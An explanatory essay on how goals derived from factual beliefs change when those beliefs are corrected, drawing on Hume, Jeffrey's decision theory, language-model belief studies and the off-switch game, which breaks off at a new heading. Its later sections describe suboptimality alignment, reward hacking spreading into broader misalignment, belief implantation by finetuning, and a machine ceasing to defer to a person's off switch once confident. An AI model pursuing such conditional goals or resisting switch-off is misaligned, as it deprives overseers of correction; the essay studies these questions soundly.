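# Derived goals that rest on factual beliefs, and what happens when the beliefs are corrected

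## Terminal goals, derived goals and the beliefs between them

A derived goal is something an agent wants only because the agent believes it serves another of its goals. A commuter wants to catch the 8:15 because she believes it will get her to work on time. If she learns that the timetable has changed and the train would make her late, she no longer wants to catch it, though she still wants to be on time. Aristotle distinguished the ends people choose for their own sake from those they choose for the sake of something else, and decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, describes exactly how the second kind depends on belief. Companies now deploy AI assistants that help users and refuse harmful requests, and this behavior may also depend on factual beliefs.

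In one case, a user gives an AI assistant a draft report and says it goes to the board at five. The assistant believes she wants it rewritten, so it rewrites the whole thing. In another, an assistant with access to a building's control system is asked to switch off the ventilation in one of the laboratories. It declines because it believes someone is working there and would be hurt.

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Suppose that the first assistant's only terminal goal is that the user get what she wants. It wants to rewrite only as a means to that goal, so rewriting is a derived goal. A supporting belief is a factual belief that connects a derived goal to the goal it serves. In this case, it is the belief that the user wants a rewrite. In the second case, the terminal goal is that nobody come to harm, the derived goal is to leave the ventilation running, and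 the supporting belief is that switching it off would hurt someone. A correction is a change in a supporting belief that brings it closer to the truth. This could happen when the user writes back that she only wanted the typing errors fixed, or when the assistant in the second case learns from the access log that the laboratory has been empty since noon.

A change of belief can also make an agent less accurate. If an intruder persuades the second assistant that an occupied laboratory is empty, its refusal may disappear just as it might after a correction. Corrections don't always benefit other people, since a cleaning robot may be useful to its owner only because it is mistaken about something. A terminal goal can be trivial or vicious. An agent can also want the same thing both as a terminal goal and as a derived one, like the copy-editor who loves rewriting and also believes that the client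 wants it. Derived goals can form chains. The first assistant wants to open the file in order to rewrite it, and each link in the chain rests on its own belief.

### Hume on false suppositions

David Hume gave the classical statement of what a corrected belief does to a goal in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). His word "passion" covers desires and aversions as well as emotions such as fear and grief. He argued that a passion, unlike a belief, is not meant to match the world, so it cannot be true or false. It can conflict with reason only through a judgment that accompanies it.

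Hume found two ways a passion can depend on a false judgment. The agent may believe in something that doesn't exist, or may misjudge causes and effects and choose means that are insufficient for the end. Either mistake can occur in both cases. In the first, the user may not want a rewrite at all, or she may want the board to approve her budget and the assistant may rewrite the prose to that end, although the board reads only the tables. In the second, the laboratory may be empty, or someone may be there but a second fan starts automatically when the first one stops, so the refusal protects no one.

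Hume wrote that once the agent sees the mistake, "our passions yield to our reason without any opposition". A man who longs for a fruit because he supposes that it tastes excellent stops longing for it when he is convinced that it does not. If he wills certain actions as means to some good, he becomes indifferent to them when he discovers that they do not bring it about. "Indifferent" is the right word for a purely derived goal, because the man has lost his only reason to perform the actions but has not come to dislike them.

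Hume's argument also implies that a supporting belief produces no goal by itself. Learning that one thing causes another, he observed, cannot concern us if we are indifferent to both. An assistant that cared nothing for the people in the building could know what stale air does to them and still have no motive to refuse. On this account, facts can redirect a desire but cannot supply the first one, nor can they show that a terminal goal is mistaken. Hume notoriously concluded that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched makes no mistake of reason. Philosophers in Kant's tradition reject this conclusion and hold that reason can judge ends as well as means. The distinction between terminal and derived goals holds on either view, though Kantians would add a second way that reasoning might change a goal.

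Hume's phrase "without any opposition" is more plausible about what an agent wants than about what it does. Later in the same section he grants that people often knowingly act against their interest, and old behaviour can continue after the agent has stopped believing the reason for it.

### Jeffrey's formula

Hume wrote as if an agent either holds a supposition or has seen through it. Most beliefs are held with some degree of confidence, and for these the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey offered a more exact treatment in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). For a finite number of possible outcomes, his measure of how desirable a proposition A is comes to this:

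V(A) = Σ_w P(w | A) × u(w)

A can be any proposition, but the useful ones here describe something the agent might do, such as "the assistant rewrites the report". Each w is a world, meaning one way things could turn out, specified in every detail that matters to the agent. P(w | A) is the probability the agent gives to that world, supposing A is true. The agent's utility function u assigns each world a number, u(w), that measures how much the agent wants that complete outcome for its own sake. V(A) is the sum over all worlds (Σ_w) of probability times utility, which makes it an average of utilities in which more likely worlds count for more.

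The earlier definitions have their places in the formula. Terminal goals belong to u and supporting beliefs to P, and a purely derived goal has no entry of its own anywhere: it appears only in the result, as a high V for some act. New information changes P. It cannot change u, because a world already includes every fact the agent cares about, so there is nothing left to learn that could make w better or worse than the agent had reckoned. (Retraining an AI system may well give it a different u, but that is a change of terminal goals and not a correction.)

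An example with invented numbers shows how the derived goal changes with the belief. The first assistant assigns utility 1 to worlds where the user wants a rewrite and gets one, and to worlds where she wants her text left alone and it is. Failing to deliver a wanted rewrite scores 0, and overwriting a text she was happy with scores −3. If p is the assistant's confidence that she wants a rewrite, and its own choice is no evidence about her wishes, then V(rewrite) = p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, and V(leave alone) = 1 − p. By contrast, an assistant that wants to rewrite things for the sake of it assigns utility 1 to every world that contains a rewrite and 0 to every other.

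| | Desirability at p = 0.9 | Desirability at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, if the assistant wants the user to get what she wants | 0.6 | −2.8 |
| Leaving the text alone, same assistant | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Rewriting, if the assistant wants to rewrite for its own sake | 1 | 1 |
| Leaving the text alone, same assistant | 0 | 0 |

Correcting p from 0.9 to 0.05 reverses the first assistant's preference without changing its utility function. The second assistant's calculation does not depend on p, so no correction to its beliefs about the user's wishes would change its preference.

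The two options have equal value for the first assistant at p = 0.8. That threshold depends entirely on u, specifically on how bad an unwanted rewrite is compared with a missed one, and changing u can move it almost anywhere. In the second case, suppose switching off the ventilation is worth 1 if nobody is hurt and −99 if someone is, while declining is worth 0. If q is the probability that someone would be hurt, V(switch off) = (1 − q) − 99q = 1 − 100q, so the assistant should refuse unless q is below one per cent. If the laboratory is in fact empty, evidence that lowers q from 0.3 to 0.05 is a large correction, but the assistant should still refuse.

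P(w | A) covers both of Hume's mistakes, since an act can fail to lead to a good world either because the supposed object is missing or because the means do not work. Causal decision theorists object that Jeffrey's formula also assigns higher value to acts that are signs of a good outcome but do nothing to bring it about. This objection does not apply to the two cases as described, because neither assistant's choice is a sign of what the user wanted or of who is in the laboratory.

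### What it means for a language model to believe something

The discussion so far assumes an agent that has beliefs. Nobody doubts that the commuter has them, but many people doubt that a language model does. A language model, the kind of system behind most AI assistants, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) divide the question of belief into whether such a system has internal representations of the world and whether it has the right dispositions to act.

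Interpretationism attributes beliefs and desires on the basis of actions alone. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes a definition from them, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. Beliefs and desires are therefore attributed together. If an assistant rewrites something for a user, the rewriting does not by itself show that the assistant believes she wants a rewrite, or that it wants to please her. The two attributions, combined with the assumption that the assistant is rational, predict the rewriting, and they are justified because they also predict other things.

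In their abstract on the directory PhilPeople, Goldstein and Lederman attribute beliefs and desires to the "instance agent", which starts afresh with each new context, rather than to the model that runs in all of them. They find a strong case that such agents have beliefs and desires, and they describe the desires with a framework that borrows the letters HHH, the field's shorthand for helpful, honest and harmless. If they are right that beliefs belong to the instance, a user who corrects the assistant in one conversation has corrected only that instance.

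Interpretationism sets a low bar for belief. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), who use the view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* to explain how a model could refer to something new, emphasise that it allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and requires neither consciousness nor intelligence. Readers who find this bar too low can follow the philosopher David Chalmers, who speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. The account of derived goals needs only these, provided the quasi-beliefs can change and the behaviour can change in response.

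Representationalists need more than accurate predictions of behavior to attribute a belief. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give the example of a model that refers to something personal the user mentioned early in the conversation. An interpretationist may say that the model formed a belief and used it. A representationalist might agree, but would also look inside the model for a representation that has that content and functions as a belief in the model's processing.

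This complaint has some force for derived goals. Suppose the user explains that she never wanted a rewrite, and the assistant keeps rewriting. If having a belief is only being predictable in a certain way, the continued rewriting counts against the claim that the assistant's belief has changed, which makes it harder to say that it now believes her and rewrites anyway. The interpretationist can reply that an attribution has to fit everything the assistant does, including how it answers a direct question about her wishes and how it handles her next file, so the continued rewriting need not be decisive. This reply seems right, but it works only if the rest of the behaviour is consistent with a single belief, and whether it is in actual models is an empirical question.

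### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested this on nine language models in three domains. In the medical domain, the model received a patient's profile from a United States health survey, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, the model received a partial transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who is a werewolf, and the unknown fact was one named player's role. In the third, the model received a description of the two conditions of a social-science experiment, and the unknown fact was whether the average outcome was higher in the first condition than in the second.

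The researchers collected 16 outputs for each of 500 cases in every domain. Three were judgments of likelihood, given as a number, a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One answered a plain question, such as whether a patient should have a screening test. For the rest, four prompts set a probability above which the model should act, four stated how much worse one kind of error was than the other, and four offered a bet. The researchers matched these three versions so that an agent maximising expected points would treat them alike. By Jeffrey's formula, a bet that wins r points if an event of probability p occurs and loses one point otherwise has a desirability of pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 1/(r + 1). The values of r were 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds from a third down to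 a twentieth.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that behind all 16 outputs for a case lies one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. With enough freedom in how z translates into answers, a single number could encode any behaviour whatever, so they restricted the translation. For a yes-or-no decision j they used

logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j above zero,

where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x). The constants α_j and β_j fix where the switch from no to yes occurs and how sharp it is. Because β_j is positive, a higher degree of belief can only make "yes" likelier. After fitting the constants on one set of cases, the researchers took new cases, inferred z from the three likelihood judgments alone and predicted the 13 decisions. They also ran the test in the other direction.

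For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would give 50, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, and the scores broadly rose with general capability. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of everything else combined, so asking such a model for a probability is a fair way to measure the one it acts on, at least in problems like these. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

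The results also give some support to Goldstein and Lederman's view of the instance. In a separate test, the researchers had two of the models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

The study offers about the most direct behavioural evidence possible that "belief" is a useful word for strong models, though Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every figure and still deny that the models believe anything. The study establishes far less about goals. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt stated the decision rule or the payoffs, so a model that switched at the right threshold showed only that it can apply someone else's utilities. Only the plain decision left the model to weigh the errors itself. Even there, a readiness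 to screen patients could equally come from valuing their health for its own sake or from wanting to give the answer a user would approve of and believing that screening is that answer. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations. Each decision was a single, self-contained choice, and the researchers never gave a model a fact that overturned its belief to see whether its decision changed.

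## What a corrected belief does to a derived goal

The assistant with the board report can show what a correction does, this time with the cost of the work included. Suppose it values a wanted rewrite at 10 and an unwanted one at −5, because the user then has to restore her own text, and suppose the effort costs 3 either way. Leaving the report alone is worth 0. If p is the probability that she wants a rewrite,

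V(rewrite) = 10p − 5(1 − p) − 3 = 15p − 8.

This is positive when p exceeds 8/15, or about 0.53. At p = 0.9 the rewrite is worth 5.5, and the assistant goes ahead. Then the user replies that she only wanted the typing errors fixed, so p falls to 0.1 and the rewrite is worth −6.5. The assistant will not rewrite the report now, but what it does instead depends on the rest of its situation.

### Four results

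| Situation | Value of rewriting | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rewrite goes into a separate file, so an unwanted one does no harm | 10p − 3 | 6 | −2 | Collapse |
| The rewrite replaces her text | 15p − 8 | 5.5 | −6.5 | Reversal into avoidance |
| The rewrite replaces her text, but the assistant could just fix the typing errors (worth 5 − 6p) | 15p − 8 | 5.5, against −0.4 for fixing errors | −6.5, against 4.4 for fixing errors | Switch to another means |
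| The rewrite replaces her text, and an independent reason adds 7 | 15p − 1 | 12.5 | 0.5 | Survival |

In a plain collapse, the goal loses its force and no other goal replaces it. The assistant that saves to a separate file stops rewriting only because the work is no longer worth the effort. It has no objection to a rewrite, and if another program could do the job without any effort on the assistant's part, the assistant would let it. At p = 0, the assistant would be exactly indifferent, in Hume's sense.

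Reversal goes further than collapse. If the rewrite replaces her text, its value at p = 0.1 is still −3.5 even with the effort left out. An assistant that noticed an automatic tool about to overwrite the file would therefore accept a loss of up to 3.5 to stop it. The assistant now has a new derived goal, which rests on the belief that she wants her text left as it is. An observer who sees only that the assistant has stopped rewriting cannot tell reversal from collapse, because the assistant's behavior differs only when a rewrite would take it no effort.

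Switching to another means is probably the most common result in ordinary life, because the terminal goal remains and there is usually more than one way to achieve it. In the table, fixing the errors is worth 6 if that is all she wants and 0 otherwise, minus 1 either way. With this second option available, the assistant prefers to rewrite only when p exceeds 13/21 (about 0.62), a higher threshold than before, because rewriting now has to be better than fixing the errors and not just better than doing nothing.

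Computer scientists have modelled such switches with systems that represent an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) describes a student who believes he has passed all his examinations, then learns that he failed one. He still wants to graduate on time, so he forms a new desire to retake the examination and replaces his old plan with one that includes extra study and a resit. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (Van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) gives a logic for the same kind of case. Each intended action has preconditions, which the agent assumes will hold, and the agent's beliefs and intentions are coherent as long as it can perform the actions with those preconditions in place. A newly learned fact can break that coherence, and the agent then has to revise. Jeffrey's formula also allows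 a precondition to become doubtful without becoming impossible, in which case the agent may or may not keep the intention.

The last row of the table describes an assistant whose operator wants every board paper in the company's house style, which gives it a reason worth 7 to rewrite whatever the user wants. It rewrites before the correction and after it, so its behaviour looks unaffected. Its motive, however, has shrunk from 12.5 to 0.5, and if further evidence brought p down to 0.05 it would stop. The second reason also has to be independent in fact. If the assistant's other reason for rewriting were that her manager would be pleased to see her get the rewrite she asked for, the same message from her would remove both. (Behaviour can also outlast every reason the agent had for it, which needs a different explanation.)

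### Thresholds and chains

A large correction can leave behaviour unchanged, as in the ventilation case, but near the threshold even a very small one can change it. If p drops from 0.54 to 0.52, the value of rewriting falls from 0.1 to −0.2, and the assistant stops. The two options have almost equal value to the assistant at such a point, but the user gets either a wholly rewritten report or an untouched one. Asking her is also most useful here. If she answers truthfully, asking first is worth 7p minus the penalty for asking, so the assistant should accept a penalty of up to 3.7 at the threshold, compared with 0.8 at p = 0.9.

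Real language models switch less sharply than this. The curves Smolin and Wilder fitted have a slope, so a small drop in belief near the threshold would produce somewhat fewer rewrites over many conversations.

A derived goal often depends on several beliefs at once. Suppose rewriting a file is worth 7 if the file is the current version, the user wants it rewritten and the assistant can finish before five, and −8 otherwise. If the assistant gives each belief an independent probability of 0.9, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, and rewriting is worth about 2.9. If it then learns that the deadline is tighter than it had thought and lowers the third probability to 0.6, the product falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.49, and rewriting is worth about −0.7. The assistant still thinks each belief is more likely true than false, but it no longer has enough reason to act.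 Adding more beliefs can have the same effect. With six independent beliefs at 0.9 each, the probability that all are true is about 0.531, just under the 0.533 needed to justify rewriting, so an agent can be fairly sure of every belief and still lack a good reason to start.

The probabilities of the beliefs can be multiplied this way only if the beliefs are independent. If they tend to be true or false together, the probability that all of them are true can be much higher than the product. A goal can also remain worth pursuing after one of the beliefs turns out to be false, if it serves the same end in a second way that doesn't depend on that belief.

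All of these calculations also assume that the evidence changes the belief, which it does not always do. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) uses the term "belief inertia" for the tendency of agents built on language models to keep earlier beliefs despite explicit observations that contradict them. Such an agent may keep pursuing a derived goal because it never changed the belief that the goal rests on.

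### When the correction is a repair and when it is a loss

An agent seldom has reason, by its own standards, to regret a correction. If the user wants her text left alone, the mistaken assistant ends up at −8 (the damage plus the wasted effort) and the corrected one at 0. Whether the correction is good for other people depends on the agent's terminal goal. Here the assistant and the user both want her to get the report she asked for, and only a false belief stood in the way, so the correction repairs the assistant's behaviour. But if someone was relying on the mistake, the correction is a loss to them.

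*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how training could lead to this. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system can perform well while pursuing a goal of its own that only happens to fit what the trainers reward. Hubinger and colleagues call this "suboptimality alignment" when the fit depends on a defect in the system's reasoning, such as missing information or unsound inference. Their example is a cleaning robot whose terminal goal is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that cleaning completely destroys the dirt, so it adopts cleaning as a derived goal and earns good scores. If it improves its model of the world after deployment and learns that the dirt still exists, it stops cleaning.

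This robot does its job only while it wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. Improvements that developers normally welcome, such as a more accurate world model or more time to reason, make it more likely to notice the error, whereas a robot that wanted clean floors would get better at its job as it learned more about dirt. Training would not have removed the error beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the robot from a well-meaning system that makes mistakes, because training selected this robot precisely because its mistakes led to good results. The robot might also do something worse than stop cleaning. If it learned only that a vacuum cleaner leaves the dirt intact, it might try burning the carpet instead, until it learned that the matter in the carpet survives as ash and gas.

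Hubinger and colleagues think a second example, which involves no false belief, may be more realistic. A system knows of one simple strategy for achieving its goal, which is also the strategy its trainers want. Given enough time, it works out a more complicated strategy that serves its own goal better but the trainers' goal worse, and switches to it. In the table's terms, this is a switch to another means.

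Their "instrumental alignment" involves a similar switch. The robot's terminal goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest way to get dust is to vacuum the floor, so clean floors are again a by-product of a derived goal. The robot is right that vacuuming the floor collects dust, and no discovery about physics would make it stop. It changes its behaviour when it finds a better source of dust, such as the soil in a potted plant. An engineer who worried only about false beliefs would find nothing wrong with this robot, although its behaviour is as conditional as that of the robot that wants less stuff to exist.

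*(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment*, a LessWrong essay that its author compares to a student's critical reading notes, extends the idea from new knowledge to new powers. In its main story, a traffic system has learned the goal of keeping queues short at red lights, which works well while it controls only the lights and lanes. When it gains control of the road signs, it shortens the queues by sending drivers on long detours. The system never deceives anyone and doesn't need to know that it is being trained. One weakness of the story, which the author points out, is that a city would presumably keep measuring total travel time and correct the system. The same objection applies to the robots, at least where someone checks the floors and can retrain the robot before much has gone wrong.

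These are thought experiments, and they concern only systems that search for plans to achieve a goal of their own. The details of the dirt example are far-fetched for a general-purpose language model, which would have learned enough physics from its training text to represent vacuumed dirt as still existing. A useful mistake would be more likely to last if it concerned something the training text barely covers, such as what the model's operators will do with its work.

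### Beliefs taught by documents

Researchers have changed what a language model believes and then observed what it does. One method is synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on thousands of generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that all treat some claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in the model Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Without mentioning the claim, the researchers then asked the model to write code for a smart oven or make a web page with a recipe. Except for the most absurd claims, the trained models often used the false facts in such tasks and defended them over several turns against a second model that argued the other side.

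The oven setting in the cake example works like a derived goal. The documents gave the model no reason to care less about whether the cake came out well. They changed its belief about how to bake a good cake, and the oven setting changed with it. Here a false belief replaced a true one, but correcting the belief should change the setting back in the same way. Models did not always act on the beliefs they were trained to hold, though. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that contained it.

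Documents can also give a model a reason for what it does. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on different documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by a love of affordable things, and the other explained the same preferences by a love of American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats, which contained statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper items in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The first model may like cream cheese because it believes cream cheese is affordable, in which case it ought to prefer Brie if it learned that Brie had become cheaper. The result is also compatible with the models having learned two clusters of preferences in which no preference depends on another.

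A little contrary training can displace a reason taught in this way. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models choose ships for trading runs, either by the rules of a fictional charter or for the greatest profit. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about the charter, and then on 8,192 sample decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the samples (2 per cent) changed to favour profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 per cent. This second model also became more likely to drop the charter the more it cost to follow. Yet in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as much as the first model did. The reason a model gives for its behaviour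 may therefore no longer have much influence on what it does.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a comparable gap with a belief about right and wrong. A model that learns reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its work is scored) often becomes misaligned in other ways too, presumably because its earlier training links such cheating with bad conduct in general. If this spread depended on a belief that cheating is bad, a model that believed otherwise should not become misaligned in these other ways. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose weaknesses, and the model came to describe it favourably, even under adversarial questioning. They then trained it on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36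 of models not trained on the documents. Telling the model during the coding training that cheating was acceptable did prevent the spread.

When the documents linked reward hacking to a preference for judging acts by their consequences, a link the model had not made before, the later training did produce that preference. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add an association but do not easily override an old one. They used one model and one set of problems, so the conclusion may not hold elsewhere. If it does, a model could state a corrected belief and defend it in argument while the old association still affected what it learned from later training.

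### Beliefs that shift during a conversation

Most users cannot retrain a model, so their corrections reach it as text in the conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much such text changes what a model says and does. They asked the model a question before and after it debated another model, faced persuasion, read at length or did research on the web. To measure actions, they gave the model a task with several tools, where choosing a tool implied taking a side. The debates and persuasion attempts concerned moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests, and the reading and research concerned politics. The percentages below are the shares of stated answers and of actions that changed. The persuasion row gives the results for appeals to information.

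| | GPT-5, statements | GPT-5, actions | Claude 4 Sonnet, statements | Claude 4 Sonnet, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Persuasion | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Research | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

Actions change along with stated beliefs, but the two only partly match. After a debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions more often than its statements, while GPT-5 did the reverse. Under persuasion, statements shifted in the first few rounds, and actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. These results are totals, so they don't show whether a model that changed its stated belief on a particular question also changed its action on that question.

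It is unclear how many of the shifts were corrections. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants follow changes in a user's opinions, distinguishes revision, which is caused by new evidence, from drift, which comes from the model's own bias without new information. Much of what Geng and colleagues observed looks closer to drift. GPT-5 changed its statements in 65.7 per cent of cases after appeals to empathy and in 64.4 per cent after endorsements by people of high status, not far below the figure for information. In the reading task, blanking out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the shift. Many of the questions were also about what is right, so a changed answer could reflect a changed value as easily as a changed factual belief. For derived goals, the study mainly shows that a long conversation can change a model's conduct without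 anyone correcting anything.

### When the goal's own categories change

In every case so far, the terminal goal stayed fixed while the agent's beliefs about the means changed. Other discoveries affect the concepts that define the goal. The robot that wants less stuff to exist might learn that matter can turn into energy, and would then have to decide whether energy counts as stuff. More facts about energy would not settle this, because nothing in the goal determines the answer.

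*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the general form of the problem. An agent's ontology is the model of the world it uses to predict and evaluate the effects of its actions, and its utility function may cover only the states in that model. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might want to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. Jeffrey's formula requires a value of u for every world the agent considers possible. The agent now has a better set of worlds but no utilities for them, so it cannot calculate whether any act is worth doing.

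De Blanc's proposal is to translate. The agent looks for a map φ that gives, for each state s in the new model, a probability for each state t in the old one, and then values the new state by the old states it corresponds to:

U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

The agent finds φ by searching for a pair of maps between the two models, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. With a good pair, the models' predictions match, both about what an action leads to and about what the agent will see. The search uses only the structure of the models, not the labels on their states.

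He tried this on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle location about equally between the old model's two inner locations. The translated goal assigns a value of 1 to the right end and 0 to everywhere else, as most people would expect.

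The same map gives a stranger result for a slightly different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right end, the translation would give a value of 1 to the fourth of the five locations and about 0.5 to the middle one. In the old model, every location was worth either 1 or 0. Adding an intermediate value may be sensible, but it goes beyond correcting a belief about means, because it gives the agent a partial preference that it couldn't have had in the old model.

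De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is not practical for large models. He also considers avoiding the problem by defining the agent's goal over its own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it adopts. He rejects this because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and an agent that cares only about its inputs may find it easier to manipulate those inputs.

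The assistant with the board report could face a small version of the same difficulty. Its goal is for the user to get what she wants. Suppose it learns that four colleagues share the account, and that two want the report rewritten and two want it left alone. No value of p is now correct, because p was the probability of a fact about one person. The assistant has to decide what "the user" refers to when there are four of them before it can work out whether to rewrite the report.

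## Helping because of a belief about what people want

Suppose the assistant with the board report has settled who its user is but still does not know what she wants. An assistance game is a mathematical model of that position. A person and a machine act in turn, both score by how far the person's wishes come true, and only the person knows what those wishes are. Researchers introduced the model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. In the version that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use, the two players try to maximise

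E[ Σ_t γ^t × R(s_t, h_t, r_t; θ) ].

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, h_t and r_t are what the person and the machine do at that step, and θ is what the person wants. R measures how good the step is for someone with that θ, γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight, and E averages over everything uncertain. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities whenever the person does something informative.

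The machine's only terminal goal is R, which has no separate term for rewriting reports or fetching coffee, so every helpful act is a derived goal that rests on a belief about θ. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog essay, gives the example of a babysitting robot instructed to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One week the park is on fire, and the mother barricades the door. A robot that only follows its instructions struggles to get past her, while a robot that wants whatever she wants takes the barricade as evidence about what she wants and stays at home.

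### Act, switch off or wait

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the assistance game to a single decision. They wanted to know when a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, the machine has one act in mind, which is worth an unknown amount U to the person. It moves first and has three options:

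- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell her what it intends to do and wait. She then switches it off, for 0, or lets it go ahead, for U.

If π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead, the machine's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

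A person who never errs allows the act when U, its value to her, is positive and stops it when U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for such a person's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be positive or negative. Waiting helps because her decision gives the machine information about what she wants.

For example, suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the machine waits for someone who never errs, it keeps the 6 and avoids the loss. If she makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, she blocks some good acts and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5. Now raise the probability that she wants the act to 0.95:

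| | Probability 0.6 | Probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time | 5 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

With the fallible person, the machine now does better by acting, so it stops deferring. If p is the probability that she wants the act and e is her error rate, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). Waiting is better when 1 − p is greater than e, so the machine defers as long as it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than she is. The threshold also depends on the stakes, like the ones for rewriting the report. If an unwanted act were worth −100 instead of −10, the machine would wait until p passed about 0.989.

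Deference is thus a derived goal that rests on the machine's beliefs that it may be wrong about her wishes and that her decision is a good guide to them. If the machine loses either belief, it stops deferring. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting at p = 0.6 would be worth only 1, and the machine would act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler does not.

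They also considered people who err more often when less is at stake. Their formula is π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. A person with a β of about 4.55 errs 10 per cent of the time when 10 is at stake and about 45 per cent of the time when only 1 is. A machine that believed this would have more reason to consult her on important matters than on trivial ones, which is how a good human assistant behaves.

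Too much uncertainty makes the machine less useful. A machine that stays at 0.6 when the evidence supports 0.95 loses half a point every time it asks the fallible person, and one that is unsure of everything has no basis for choosing which acts to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result for a machine that estimates a person's utilities from the preferences she communicates. The machine never bypasses her if she is fully rational, but otherwise it defers to her only if its estimates include some uncertainty.

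### Fully updated deference

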